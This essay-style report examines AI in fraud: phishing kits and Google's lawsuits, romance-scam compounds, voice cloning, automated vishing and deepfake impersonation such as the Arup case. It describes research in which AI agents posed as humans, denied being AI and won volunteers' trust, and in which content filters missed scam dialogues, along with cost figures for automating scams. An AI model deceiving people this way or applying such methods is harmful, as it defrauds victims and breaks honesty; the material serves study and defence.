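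The largest omission from Heiding and colleagues' estimate is the work that follows a click. Someone has to log in to the stolen account, get past the bank's checks and move the money, and the researchers acknowledge that leaving out this time makes phishing look more profitable than it is. They also leave out money mules. If mules and launderers take half of the average $136 theft, the break-even point at a 10% click rate rises from 69,000 targets to about 223,000. But that average comes from mostly small thefts, and a password that opens a company's payment system can be worth far more.

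### Phishing kits and toll texts

Most scammers do not need to spend $16,120 on software, because they can rent it. A phishing kit is a ready-made package for building fake websites and collecting what victims type into them, and its makers often sell it by subscription. Scammers use these kits for many of the text messages about unpaid road tolls and undelivered parcels.

A typical American version is made to look like a notice from E-ZPass, an electronic toll system, requesting a small overdue payment. The link opens a copy of the toll company's site, where the victim enters a card number. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site on cybercrime, describes how thieves then load the card into a mobile wallet on their own phone. The bank sends the cardholder a one-time code to approve this, and the fake site asks for that code too. The thieves can then use the phone to pay with the victim's card.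 The toll is a pretext for getting the card details, and few people question a bill for a few dollars.

In November 2025 Google sued the makers of Lighthouse, a phishing kit that offered more than 600 templates imitating over 400 organisations. Krebs on Security reported that scams using it had reached more than a million victims in 120 countries. Google said a court order shut Lighthouse down within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini*.

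Seven months later, Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* announced another suit, against a group the company calls the "Outsider Enterprise", over a kit called Outsider. The complaint alleges that the group rented out the kit for $88 a week or $200 a month, and that its members used Google's own AI model, Gemini, to generate fake websites. The Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* reports that this was Google's first suit over the misuse of Gemini for scams on American consumers. Subscribers got nearly 300 templates, a live record of what victims typed and a dashboard showing how each campaign was doing. The texts warned of problems with a brokerage account or promised rewards from a phone company.

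In five months, Google detected more than 1.59 million web addresses linked to the group, according to the complaint quoted in *Google Joins the Fight Against Fraud* by the law firm Baird Holm. eWeek's *Google Lawsuit* reports that the group sent 2.5 million texts to Android users in one two-week period. Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian-language report, *Google подав до суду на китайську кіберзлочинну організацію* (2026), cites an FBI spokesperson who told TechCrunch that criminals had used the platform to steal at least 3.87 million cards since July 2023, with estimated losses of $1.9 billion. Google spoke only of losses in the millions.

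The FBI figures average about $490 a card, more than three times the payoff in Heiding's calculation. However, a gang that sells stolen card details receives only part of what the cardholder or bank loses. The FBI figures also do not measure how much AI added to the losses. The count begins in July 2023, months before Google released Gemini, and Lighthouse grew large by selling templates.

In this case AI did the web designer's work. The lures Google describes were generic texts sent in huge numbers, unlike the researched emails in the two experiments. If a generic text did as well as a generic email in the German study and cost one cent to send, about 1,750 texts would cover a month's subscription. So a gang that can send millions of texts may not need personalisation, even though it raises the income from each message. The gang's limits are more likely to be phone companies' filters and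 the number of stolen cards it can use before banks cancel them.

In late June a federal judge in New York barred the group from using Gemini and other AI tools for text scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. Google does not know who the defendants are and believes they are abroad, so in practice the order mainly helps Google and others take down websites and accounts. The FBI also seized several of the group's domains. Schneier, who co-wrote Heiding's study, wrote in *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini* (2026) that he was "not sure this will have any effect". His doubt has some support so far, since Outsider was already running when the court closed Lighthouse, and a scammer who loses one kit can subscribe to another the same day.

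### How much phishing is written by AI

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on LLM-written phishing, cites an industry report in which 82.6% of the phishing emails analysed showed signs of AI use. This may be roughly right, since an LLM is now the easiest way to write any email in a foreign language. But "signs of AI use" could cover anything from a corrected sentence to a fully automated attack, and the percentage doesn't measure whether the emails worked any better.

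Recognising AI text is also getting harder. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether an LLM had written an email, it did better on emails from GPT-3.5 than on those from newer models. An estimate that depends on spotting AI text could therefore miss the most capable users, and could also count careful human writing as AI.

The same review cites another industry figure, a click rate of up to 54% for AI phishing, against about 12% for traditional campaigns. Heiding's team found the same rates among its 101 recruits. If the industry report took its numbers from that study, they add no evidence from real attacks.

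Chen and colleagues also cite $10.3 million in reported losses for 2025 from phishing that involved LLMs, far less than the $1.9 billion the FBI attributes to Outsider alone over three years. Victims who type a card number into a fake toll site cannot tell whether Gemini wrote its code, so their reports will miss most uses of this kind.

### Using LLMs to catch phishing

The same models can also screen incoming email. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 381 emails, with the sender's address, and asked how likely each was to be suspicious. With scores of 50% or more counted as detections, Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment and flagged two legitimate emails.

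The wording of the question made a large difference. In the 2023 study, an earlier Claude model recognised the malicious purpose of only 25% of the GPT-written emails when asked what each email was for, but it identified all of them when asked whether each email was suspicious. Mistral's model, however, flagged many harmless emails when the question mentioned suspicion.

Only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate, far too few to show that the false positive rate is low. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 18. Even a 2% error rate would be a nuisance in practice, because among 1,000 emails of which ten are phishing, the filter would flag about 20 legitimate ones.

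The phishing emails were not very representative either. The researchers generated most of them with various models, using a single set of instructions, and Claude caught all of these. All of its misses were among the 53 ordinary phishing emails from public collections and a researcher's inbox, of which it caught 81%. Real attackers would also test their messages against the filter and rewrite any that it caught.

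Conventional filters seem to struggle with personalised emails. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. They think it is very hard to recognise such emails from the wording alone, because a fake conference invitation reads like a real one. A campaign is easier to spot from reused sender names and web domains. In the other study, Claude often cited the sender's address in its explanations too, so part of its success may have come from clues outside the text.

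Screening 1,000 emails with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus costs between $3 and $9, according to Heiding and colleagues, who measured accuracy on older models. They calculate that Claude Opus, the most expensive, would pay for itself if at least 1.12% of incoming emails were phishing and 0.6% of clicks led to a loss of $136. By one industry estimate, about 1% of emails are phishing, so screening would come close to breaking even.

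That threshold is too low, because their formula produces it only if every phishing email that gets through is clicked. At a click rate of 10%, the threshold rises to about 11%. Using the median conversion rate of 2.35% as well lowers it to about 2.9%, still nearly three times the estimated share of phishing. On these figures, running a top model over every email costs more than it saves in small thefts. A firm could still save money by running the model only on emails that a cheaper filter marks as doubtful. A successful attack could also cost the firm more than $136, since one stolen password can lead to a redirected supplier payment or a breach of the whole network.

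## Romance and investment scams

A phishing victim can lose money within minutes of opening a message, but romance-baiting and investment scams like Helen's take far more conversation. Much of that conversation comes from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal syndicates put trafficked people to work. If an LLM can win a victim's trust by itself, it could do most of the work these people do.

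### Contact, trust-building and extraction

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* gives the most detailed account of how scammers divide the work. Between 2022 and 2025, Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held other roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so they are not a random sample. They described a scam in three stages, which the researchers call hook, line and sinker.

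Workers first make contact through "wrong number" texts or dating profiles registered with bought identities. In the first few chats they ask about the target's job, family and investment experience, and they drop anyone who has little money, replies rarely or stays suspicious. They do this screening by hand, whereas 419 emails rely on an absurd story to put off unlikely victims. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to Myanmar, posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean called Ella. Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) reports that he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift and, according to records he smuggled out, targeted some 50,000 in a month. Most of the 50,000 probably received little more than a greeting.

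In the second stage, workers build trust with daily messages, following a playbook and an invented life story. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask about the details of her work. The character occasionally made small investments and "longed for love".

In the last stage, a senior operator usually takes over to extract the money. The victim puts money into a fake trading platform, which one insider said costs a little over $200 to buy. The first withdrawals often succeed, but when the victim tries to take out a larger sum, the scammers demand taxes or fees. *The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) describes an American who started with $1,000 and lost more than $70,000 before the platform blocked access.

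In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13%, about 40 people, handled extraction, management, money laundering and technology. The researchers conclude that 87% of the labour could be automated. The percentage comes from a single division, but insiders consistently said that low-level workers did the first two stages.

### How the syndicates use AI

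The insiders who described their daily use of ChatGPT said they used it to improve the tone of messages, translate them, and draft replies to victims. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Fewer than 35% described trials in which one worker used an LLM to answer several victims at once. Nobody described an AI that ran the whole trust-building stage.

Specialised software now combines these functions. In *Deceptive by Design*, a report for the security nonprofit C4ADS, Di Girolamo (2026) examined tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. KT Smart Translation handles more than 100 languages and can translate chats into Chinese for overseers to read. It includes a chatbot, built on GPT-4, that workers can feed with facts about a profession so they can pose as a member of it. SCRM Champion writes automatic replies and lets scammers pass targets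 to one another. CloudSeven takes random screenshots of workers' desktops and uses AI to report on their behaviour to their bosses.

Scammers who bought such tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to an analysis that the blockchain firm TRM Labs did for the Associated Press. Nobody knows how much they would have made without the software. Di Girolamo worked largely from the tools' code and advertising, which show what the tools can do but not how much they improve a scam.

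The companies that make the models have found scammers using them in similar ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes banned accounts, apparently run from Cambodia, that translated and wrote comments for a romance-baiting network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes that the groups the company banned were adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it.

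OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case from early 2026 in which a fake dating agency in Cambodia targeted young Indonesian men with a mix of manual prompting and an automated chatbot, a combination OpenAI called unusual. Criminals can also buy ready-made automation. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes* mentions a Telegram bot for romance scams in several languages.

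These reports cover only users the companies caught. They leave out gangs that run open models on their own computers, as a fully automated operation would have good reason to do. Detection may also depend on information from outside the AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran romance, investment, gambling and police impersonation scams. OpenAI began investigating the network after a lead from WhatsApp.

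### A week of conversation with an AI

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an LLM could handle the trust-building stage alone. They recruited 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. For a week, each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, without knowing that one was an AI agent. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

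Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the agent's messages. Each morning the software gave the model a persona, an agenda for the day, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. The software also added small typos, split long replies into shorter messages and waited before sending them. If the volunteer went quiet, the agent could restart the conversation. On the fourth day the agent claimed to be ill, to win sympathy. On the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve an app, and on the seventh it asked the volunteer to download that app.

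About 46% of the volunteers (roughly ten people) did what the AI asked, while 18% (roughly four) did what the human partner asked. Volunteers also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007). They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called talking to it "almost addictive".

The evidence for a difference in trust is stronger than the evidence for a difference in compliance. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the strength of the compliance result depends on how many people agreed to both requests. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If none of them did, the p-value is about 0.18, which is weak evidence. The two partners also recommended different apps. The human recommended a puzzle and the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred one of the apps.

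The experiment doesn't show whether the AI would outperform a real scammer. The human partners were university staff who had six hours' training and did the chatting as part of their regular work. A scam compound worker has months of practice and may be beaten for missing a quota. But someone handling 100 chats at once cannot give each victim much attention, and volunteers praised the AI for its attentiveness.

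The experiment is even weaker evidence of how many people would send money, because the app was harmless, the volunteers had agreed to talk, and a week is short for this kind of scam. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 guessed which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but people may have noticed signs of AI earlier and had no reason to act on them, as they would have if asked for their savings. The experiment does show that an LLM can keep up a friendship by text for a week and win more trust than a briefly trained person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and current models would probably do better.

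### Why safeguards missed the conversations

The researchers also asked three models playing the persona, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whether they were AI. They asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. All three kept up the human persona every time.

The researchers then tested three content filters on 250 seven-day romance-baiting dialogues written by GPT-4.1. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, Meta's 2.0% and Google's 1.6%. The researchers checked the flagged dialogues and judged every one a false positive, so the paper reports a detection rate of 0.0%. In each case the filter had flagged something innocent, such as an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness, which it classed as harassment.

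Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of dialogues from tax scams, where the scammer makes threats. The romance dialogues covered only the first two stages, in which the scammer is friendly. The OpenAI and Google filters screen mainly for abusive language and failed on every type of scam. The test therefore shows that these filters are unsuitable for detecting scams, but it is little evidence of whether a purpose-built detector could work.

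Researchers have suggested analysing the whole conversation for signs such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment. This would probably work better, but genuine couples also become close quickly and discuss money, so false positives would be a problem. If a human scammer takes over from the AI before money comes up, the AI company may never see that part of the conversation.

### When AI is cheaper than a trafficked worker

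Insiders told the researchers that the main barrier to automation was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying to send requests to a commercial model through an API. Amerhauser and Thill, who did their research in 2024, report several of the costs of keeping a worker. The table uses these to estimate a monthly cost. The middle column contains assumptions, and the figure for food, housing and guards is a guess.

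| Cost | Reported figure | Assumption | Monthly cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $300 to $700 a month, if paid | $500 | $500 |
| Buying the worker from another compound | $1,000 to $15,000 in Cambodia | $6,000, spread over a year | $500 |
| Police bribes | $30,000 a month, alleged at one compound | Shared among 300 workers | $100 |
| Food, housing and guards | None | $300 | $300 |
| Total | | | $1,400 |

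If the worker sends 1,000 messages a day, a little over one a minute in a 14-hour shift, that makes 30,000 a month at 4.7 cents each. In the simulated furniture scam, a whole conversation cost about 1.5 cents. A romance agent has to reread its persona and the chat history before each reply, so this estimate assumes 1.5 cents for each message. The AI would then cost $450 a month, about a third as much as the worker.

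But some workers cost much less than $1,400. Apart from the recruiter's fee, a gang that recruits someone with a false job advertisement and never pays him has only the last two costs, which total $400 a month. The insiders' claim is therefore plausible for the most heavily exploited workers, particularly at the API prices of 2024 and 2025. Debt lowers the cost further. Amerhauser and Thill mention a worker whose entire $600 monthly salary went to repaying his employer.

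Willing workers cost much more than forced ones. A former worker quoted in BusinessWorld's *Inside Southeast Asia’s scam compounds* (2026) estimated that 40% of the people in his compound worked there by choice and earned about $5,000 a month. If he is right, each of their messages costs about 18 cents, including bribes and upkeep. A gang trying to save money would replace these workers first and keep the people it holds by force.

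Labour costs may not be the gang's main concern, however. *Forced Scamming*, a page by the anti-trafficking charity IJM, quotes an estimate that each worker brings in $300 to $400 a day in profit, or $9,000 to $12,000 a month. Replacing a $1,400 worker with a $450 AI would add only about a tenth to that monthly profit, and the saving would disappear if the AI took a tenth less from victims. A gang therefore has more to gain from an AI that persuades more people than from one that is just cheaper, which makes the conversion rate the most important unknown.

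Persuading more victims would also require more people for the final stage, extraction. Insiders said bosses would not risk automating it, because one mistake could waste weeks of preparation. If AI doubled the number of victims ready to invest, the 40 or so senior staff in the division of 300 would have to handle twice as many. The gang could train some of its former chat workers to help them, but would then save less on labour.

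### Estimating revenue from the blockchain

Researchers often estimate scam gangs' income from cryptocurrency payments. A blockchain publicly records every payment in a cryptocurrency, including the sending and receiving addresses but not their owners' names. Once an investigator has linked an address to a scam, for example through a victim's report, anyone can add up what it received and follow the money to other addresses.

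This method can miss a great deal because investigators can't count payments to addresses they haven't identified. Launderers also use "mixers", services that pool many people's funds and pay them out at random. The total can also be too high if the same money passes through two of a gang's addresses and investigators count both payments.

Some of the money comes from sources other than scam victims. Amerhauser and Thill cite an analysis that found wallets connected to one large compound in Myanmar had received hundreds of millions of dollars, including ransoms from workers' families. They also report that Huione Guarantee, an online marketplace, processed $49 billion from 2021 onwards in what appeared to be mostly illicit payments. Huione denied the allegations. Scammers bought software and money laundering services through such marketplaces, so the $49 billion measures turnover, not victims'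 losses.

A UN human rights report cites estimates of at least 300,000 people working in scam operations across Southeast Asia, according to Global Issues' *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026). At the estimated profit of $350 a day each, they would make about $38 billion a year, which is close to the €35 billion in the headline of *Asian scam operations worth €35 billion spreading across the world, UN warns* (Blackburn, 2025). Both the headcount and the profit figure are very rough, and some of the 300,000 must be managers or technicians, so the match may be partly luck.

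### Would automation reduce trafficking?

Gressel and colleagues expect police pressure to speed up automation, because a gang that uses software instead of workers doesn't need a crowded building that police can raid. The recent crackdowns partly test this prediction. In January 2026 Cambodia announced that it would eradicate the scam industry by April. *Southeast Asia's whack-a-mole scam economy* (Franceschini, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports that police raided some operations, while many others shut down to wait out the campaign and released their workers or moved them elsewhere. The former worker quoted by BusinessWorld said that much of the infrastructure remained and that some compounds were reportedly filling up again.

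Thailand cut electricity and internet to Myanmar's border areas in early 2025, but the scam compounds there came back online, some through Starlink satellite dishes. After another crackdown that autumn, the Associated Press reported that satellite images analysed by the charity International Justice Mission showed at least 25 new compounds deeper inside the country. So far, gangs under pressure have mostly moved their workers rather than replacing them with AI.

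There is also no sign yet that AI use has reduced trafficking. By July 2026, at least a year after the interviews about ChatGPT, the UN's migration agency said its caseload of people trafficked into scam centres was growing, according to the Associated Press's *Criminal gangs increasingly lure people to work in online scam centers* (2026). Crackdowns may explain part of the growth, since they release people who then ask for help.

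AI can make trafficked workers more useful to scam gangs. Di Girolamo argues that translation software lets compounds recruit people regardless of the languages they speak. The migration agency reports that many trafficking victims are educated English speakers, so language skills probably still matter, but a gang no longer has to find a Portuguese speaker to target Brazilians. If AI also lets each worker handle more scam targets, each worker brings in more money, and the gang has a reason to acquire more workers as long as there are more people to deceive.

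Gangs also make money from the workers themselves. Families have paid ransoms of $3,000 to $100,000, according to Amerhauser and Thill, and compounds sell workers to one another. A gang that switched entirely to AI would lose this income.

AI also lets people who could never have run a scam compound run romance and investment scams. Someone with a laptop and a romance bot doesn't need guards or dormitories, but still needs accounts, a fake platform and a way to launder the money. These scams would add to those run from compounds, except where both target the same victims. Over the next few years, automation is therefore more likely to increase the number of scams than to replace the compounds. That could change if AI became clearly more persuasive than people, or if raids made the buildings too expensive to keep.

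Even then, the workers would not necessarily be safe. Compounds can sell people they no longer need, and those they release may have no way home. Franceschini and colleagues write that after the Cambodian closures, people from dozens of countries were stranded on the streets of Phnom Penh, many without money or documents.

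## Impersonation by chat, voice and video

Romance scammers usually invent a character, but other scammers pose as someone the victim already trusts, such as a grandson, a company's finance chief or the fraud team at a bank. Before AI, a criminal could impersonate any of these people in writing, but imitating a voice the victim knew well was hard, and passing for that person on video was nearly impossible. Voice clones and deepfakes make both much easier.

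### How voice cloning works

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes the two main parts of voice-cloning software. An encoder reduces a recording of the target to a compact description of what makes the voice distinctive. A decoder then produces new speech with those characteristics from either typed text or a recording of someone else talking.

Voice-cloning software needs very little audio of the target because it has already learned from many other speakers how voices vary. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) gave the amount needed as a few seconds to a few minutes, and *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) gives it as under 30 seconds. An industry executive told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that cloning a voice for a scam took 20 hours of recordings eight years ago and takes three seconds of audio now. Three seconds may be too little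 for a good clone, but anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking has probably supplied enough.

Voice cloning is also cheap. ElevenLabs offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*). A magician received $150 for using its service to fake President Biden's voice for a robocall in January 2024.

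A scammer can use a voice clone in several ways. The easiest is to type a few sentences and play the resulting clip over the phone, but a clip can't answer questions. With live conversion, software changes the scammer's voice as they speak, so they can answer any question, but every call still needs a person. An LLM connected to speech software can hold the call by itself, and it is the only one of these methods that saves the caller's labour.

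### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings each. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They said yes about 80% of the time when one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the median listener said yes only 11% of the time. In a second experiment, another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated.

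Two larger studies also asked people to spot AI voices. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game with recordings from 138 speech systems. For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave each of 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of one call to judge. Most of the calls were scams, and some of the callers were human.

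| Study | Listeners | AI voices recognised as AI | Real voices recognised as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 4,100, including transcript readers | 70.3% | 24.3% to 45.8% |

In the scam-call study, listeners recognised 70% of the AI callers, but they also took between 54% and 76% of the human callers for AI. They suspected most callers of being AI and could barely tell the two apart. Müller and Choong found a milder version of the same problem. Their players were almost as good at recognising fakes as players of a similar game in 2021, but the share of real recordings they accepted had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. They recognised only 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial services, which scammers can easily get.

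Listeners did worse in some smaller studies. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 people judged 16 openings of scam calls and got 37.5% right, which is worse than chance. The human speakers were reading scripts with the "uh"s and "um"s written in, which may be why listeners took most of them for AI. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings that sounded synthetic. The listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, yet they rated its quality differently from that of real speech, so they apparently heard a difference but didn't recognise it as a sign that the speech was synthetic.

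According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many studies find that people detect voice deepfakes with 60% to 80% accuracy. It is unclear whether age affects accuracy. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which older people did worse. Müller and Choong found no such trend, but their age comparison only covers participants aged 18 to 49, so it can't show how well pensioners would do.

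Even 70% accuracy would not stop a scam that is cheap to run. If seven in ten people recognised the fake and hung up, the scammer could make up the lost income with about three times as many calls. People in these experiments were also usually listening for fakes, whereas someone answering the phone at home is not.

### Scam calls without a human caller

Vishing is phishing by phone call. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues ran the first large test of fully automated vishing, described in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024). They tried their system, ViKing, on 240 people, who each played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls. Two of the calls were harmless. In the other, ViKing posed as someone like an IT support specialist and tried to obtain a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number.

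ViKing got the information from 52% of the participants. The researchers told one group of 60 only to behave professionally, and 77% of them disclosed it. They told another group of 60 that criminals had already targeted the company by phone and that staff had a duty to protect its information, and 33% of them still disclosed it. The secrets were fictional and nobody stood to lose anything, so real secretaries would probably be more careful.

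The system did not sound very human. It often took around two seconds to respond, and it interrupted people who paused. When the researchers revealed that the caller was an AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Some of that may be hindsight, and they may have noticed during one of the harmless calls. But if 82% recognised the AI and 52% gave up the information, at least a third must have done both. Recognising an AI voice does little to protect people who think it is normal for a company to use one.

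A scam call cost ViKing's operators about 39 cents, mostly for the synthetic voice, and lasted just under two minutes. A human caller would cost about $1.05 for the same time at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, or about 7 cents at the global average of $2.25. In 2024, the AI was therefore cheaper than a caller on the average American wage but much more expensive than one on the global average.

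In the scam-call study by Heiding and colleagues, which used newer voice models, 16.5% of participants across five scam stories said they would or might do what the caller asked. This probably overstates the danger, because it includes people who were unsure and because participants judged recordings rather than taking calls. The share was 36% for a cloned voice posing as a sister in distress, but about 10% for a call about a MasterCard account, based on the reported odds ratio. How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than any other factor measured, whether or not listeners thought the caller was human.

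The researchers estimate that a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI models would earn $1 to $3 an hour. If they assumed the same $34.55 hourly wage as the email study, the human caller would bring in about $7.50 an hour before wages, and a caller on the global average wage would make a profit of about $5 an hour. On a single phone line, the AI would therefore earn less than a low-paid caller. But a gang can add lines without recruiting anyone. One line calling nonstop would take 226 to 655 days to pay back the estimated $16,120 cost of building the system, while 100 lines would take between two days and a week.

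### A relative in trouble

In a family emergency scam, the caller pretends to be a relative who has had an accident or been arrested and needs money at once. Criminals did this long before AI. The caller would sob "Gran, it's me" over a bad line, and the frightened grandmother would supply the name herself. But even a good actor could not reproduce a particular grandson's voice on demand.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested voice cloning with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a call in that voice that appeared to come from that person's phone number. The participants found the combination highly persuasive, particularly for a family emergency. The study was small and can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the familiar number, which scammers can fake without AI.

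The cloned sister's 36% in the larger survey doesn't isolate the effect of cloning either. A human voice got 24%, but with a different story, about a grandmother and the police, which may explain some of the gap. Listeners also heard a stranger's voice described as their sister's. A clone of a voice they knew might have been more convincing, or they might have noticed small mistakes in it.

In this scam, the cloned voice only has to cry for a few seconds before a "police officer" or "lawyer" takes the phone and explains where to send the money. The clone makes the story believable, but unless an AI also plays the officer, a person still has to do most of the talking. In that case the clone saves little labour, and the scammer gains because a larger share of targets send money.

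The participants in the small study saw no quick defence except a codeword agreed with family or friends. Hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number also works, because faking the number on an incoming call does not divert calls made to that number. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes a study in which telling people how realistic AI voices have become protected them better than traditional warnings did. Such messages could also make people distrust genuine calls more often, but checking one usually takes only a minute.

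### The video call at Arup

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the engineering firm's chief financial officer in Britain. It said he had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. Over about a week he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five local bank accounts.

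Everyone else on the call was fake. A police officer quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024) said that the scammers had made the deepfakes from public YouTube footage and recorded them in advance. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, adds that the employee never really interacted with the people on screen. The scammers gave an instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message. Police told The Standard that such scammers usually claim to be very busy and leave at once so that the victim cannot ask questions.

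The first message had made the employee suspicious, so the video probably convinced him. It showed him several colleagues he expected to see, with the right faces and voices, which impostors could not have done without AI. Skilled impostors could have written the messages themselves, and a good mimic might have managed a phone call. AI may have contributed little beyond the video, because the scammers still had to study the company, set up the accounts and direct the transfers.

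Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). The criminals had not broken into any of the company's systems. Greig later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes and was not very convincing, but he was surprised at how much was possible in that time.

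With $25 million at stake, the cost of the deepfake hardly mattered. A gang would have paid actors thousands of dollars for the same effect, but no actor could provide it. As the tools get cheaper, smaller thefts become more worthwhile. In May 2024, scammers used altered video of another finance chief to take nearly HK$4 million (about $510,000) from a trading company in Hong Kong. In 2019, according to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats*, criminals took $243,000 from a British energy subsidiary using only an imitation of a German chief executive's voice on the phone.

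The method has also spread beyond company payments. In the largest Hong Kong fraud of the first nine months of 2025, scammers used a deepfake to pose as an acquaintance of the victim and redirect transfers of virtual assets, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. The victim lost HK$145 million, or about $19 million.

A simple question would have exposed the recordings used in the Arup fraud, but a scammer using a live deepfake could answer it. A company is therefore safer if staff must confirm any unusual payment by calling a number they already have.

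### A caller from the bank

The US Federal Trade Commission, which collects reports from scam victims, says that several of the scams that cost victims the most begin with a false security warning, often in a bank's name (FTC, 2026). The scammer tells the customer that someone is about to empty her account and persuades her to move the money to "protect" it. She may then lose all the money she has available.

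AI adds least to this scam on any single call. Customers don't know what the fraud team sounds like, so the scammer doesn't have to clone anyone's voice. A calm stranger with a suitable accent is enough, especially one who already knows the customer's name and part of a card number. In the three British disputes over one-time codes described earlier, an ordinary human caller could have done everything the scammer did.

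But a skilled impostor can make only so many calls in a day, and may not have the right accent for every country. Speech software solves both problems. At ViKing's cost of 39 cents a call, a scam that takes $2,000 from each victim breaks even if about one call in 5,000 succeeds, not counting the cost of money mules. So the low compliance with the MasterCard call in the survey would not deter a gang with automated callers.

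A codeword would also work here, but only if the customer insists on hearing it. In one of the British cases, the customer had a password but did not insist on hearing it. Ringing the number printed on the card gives the same protection and leaves the customer nothing to remember.

### Attacks on banks' identity checks

Banks also use voices and faces to recognise their customers. A criminal who can imitate a customer well enough may be able to deceive the bank directly, without the customer knowing. Taking money this way is unauthorised fraud.

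Voice login software scores how closely a caller's voice matches a stored sample. The bank has to accept imperfect matches because a genuine customer may have a cold or a bad line. A good clone may match as closely as that customer does. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that a voice was never a unique imprint of a person.

Banks can add software that looks for signs of synthetic speech. The detector in Müller and Choong's study classified 94.5% of recordings correctly, far more than the human players did, but only 83.7% of recordings from the type of model that dominates open-source voice software. The researchers note that such detectors often do badly on systems they were not trained on. One of the two researchers also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice technology.

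False positives are the larger problem. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5.5% of genuine callers and one caller in 1,000 is using a clone. The detector would flag about 55 genuine customers for every criminal who calls. A bank can't turn all of them away, so it needs another way to check them. Banks usually treat a matching voice as one piece of evidence and ask for another, such as approval in the app on the customer's phone, before a caller can change details or move money.

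Someone opening an account online often has to photograph an identity document and then take a selfie or short video. Software compares the two faces and checks that a live person is in front of the camera. To get past these checks, criminals can use a stolen document and swap its owner's face onto their own. According to the Hong Kong government, police arrested nine people in August 2023 on suspicion of using stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for online loans. The loans totaled HK$200,000 (about US$26,000) over about ten months.

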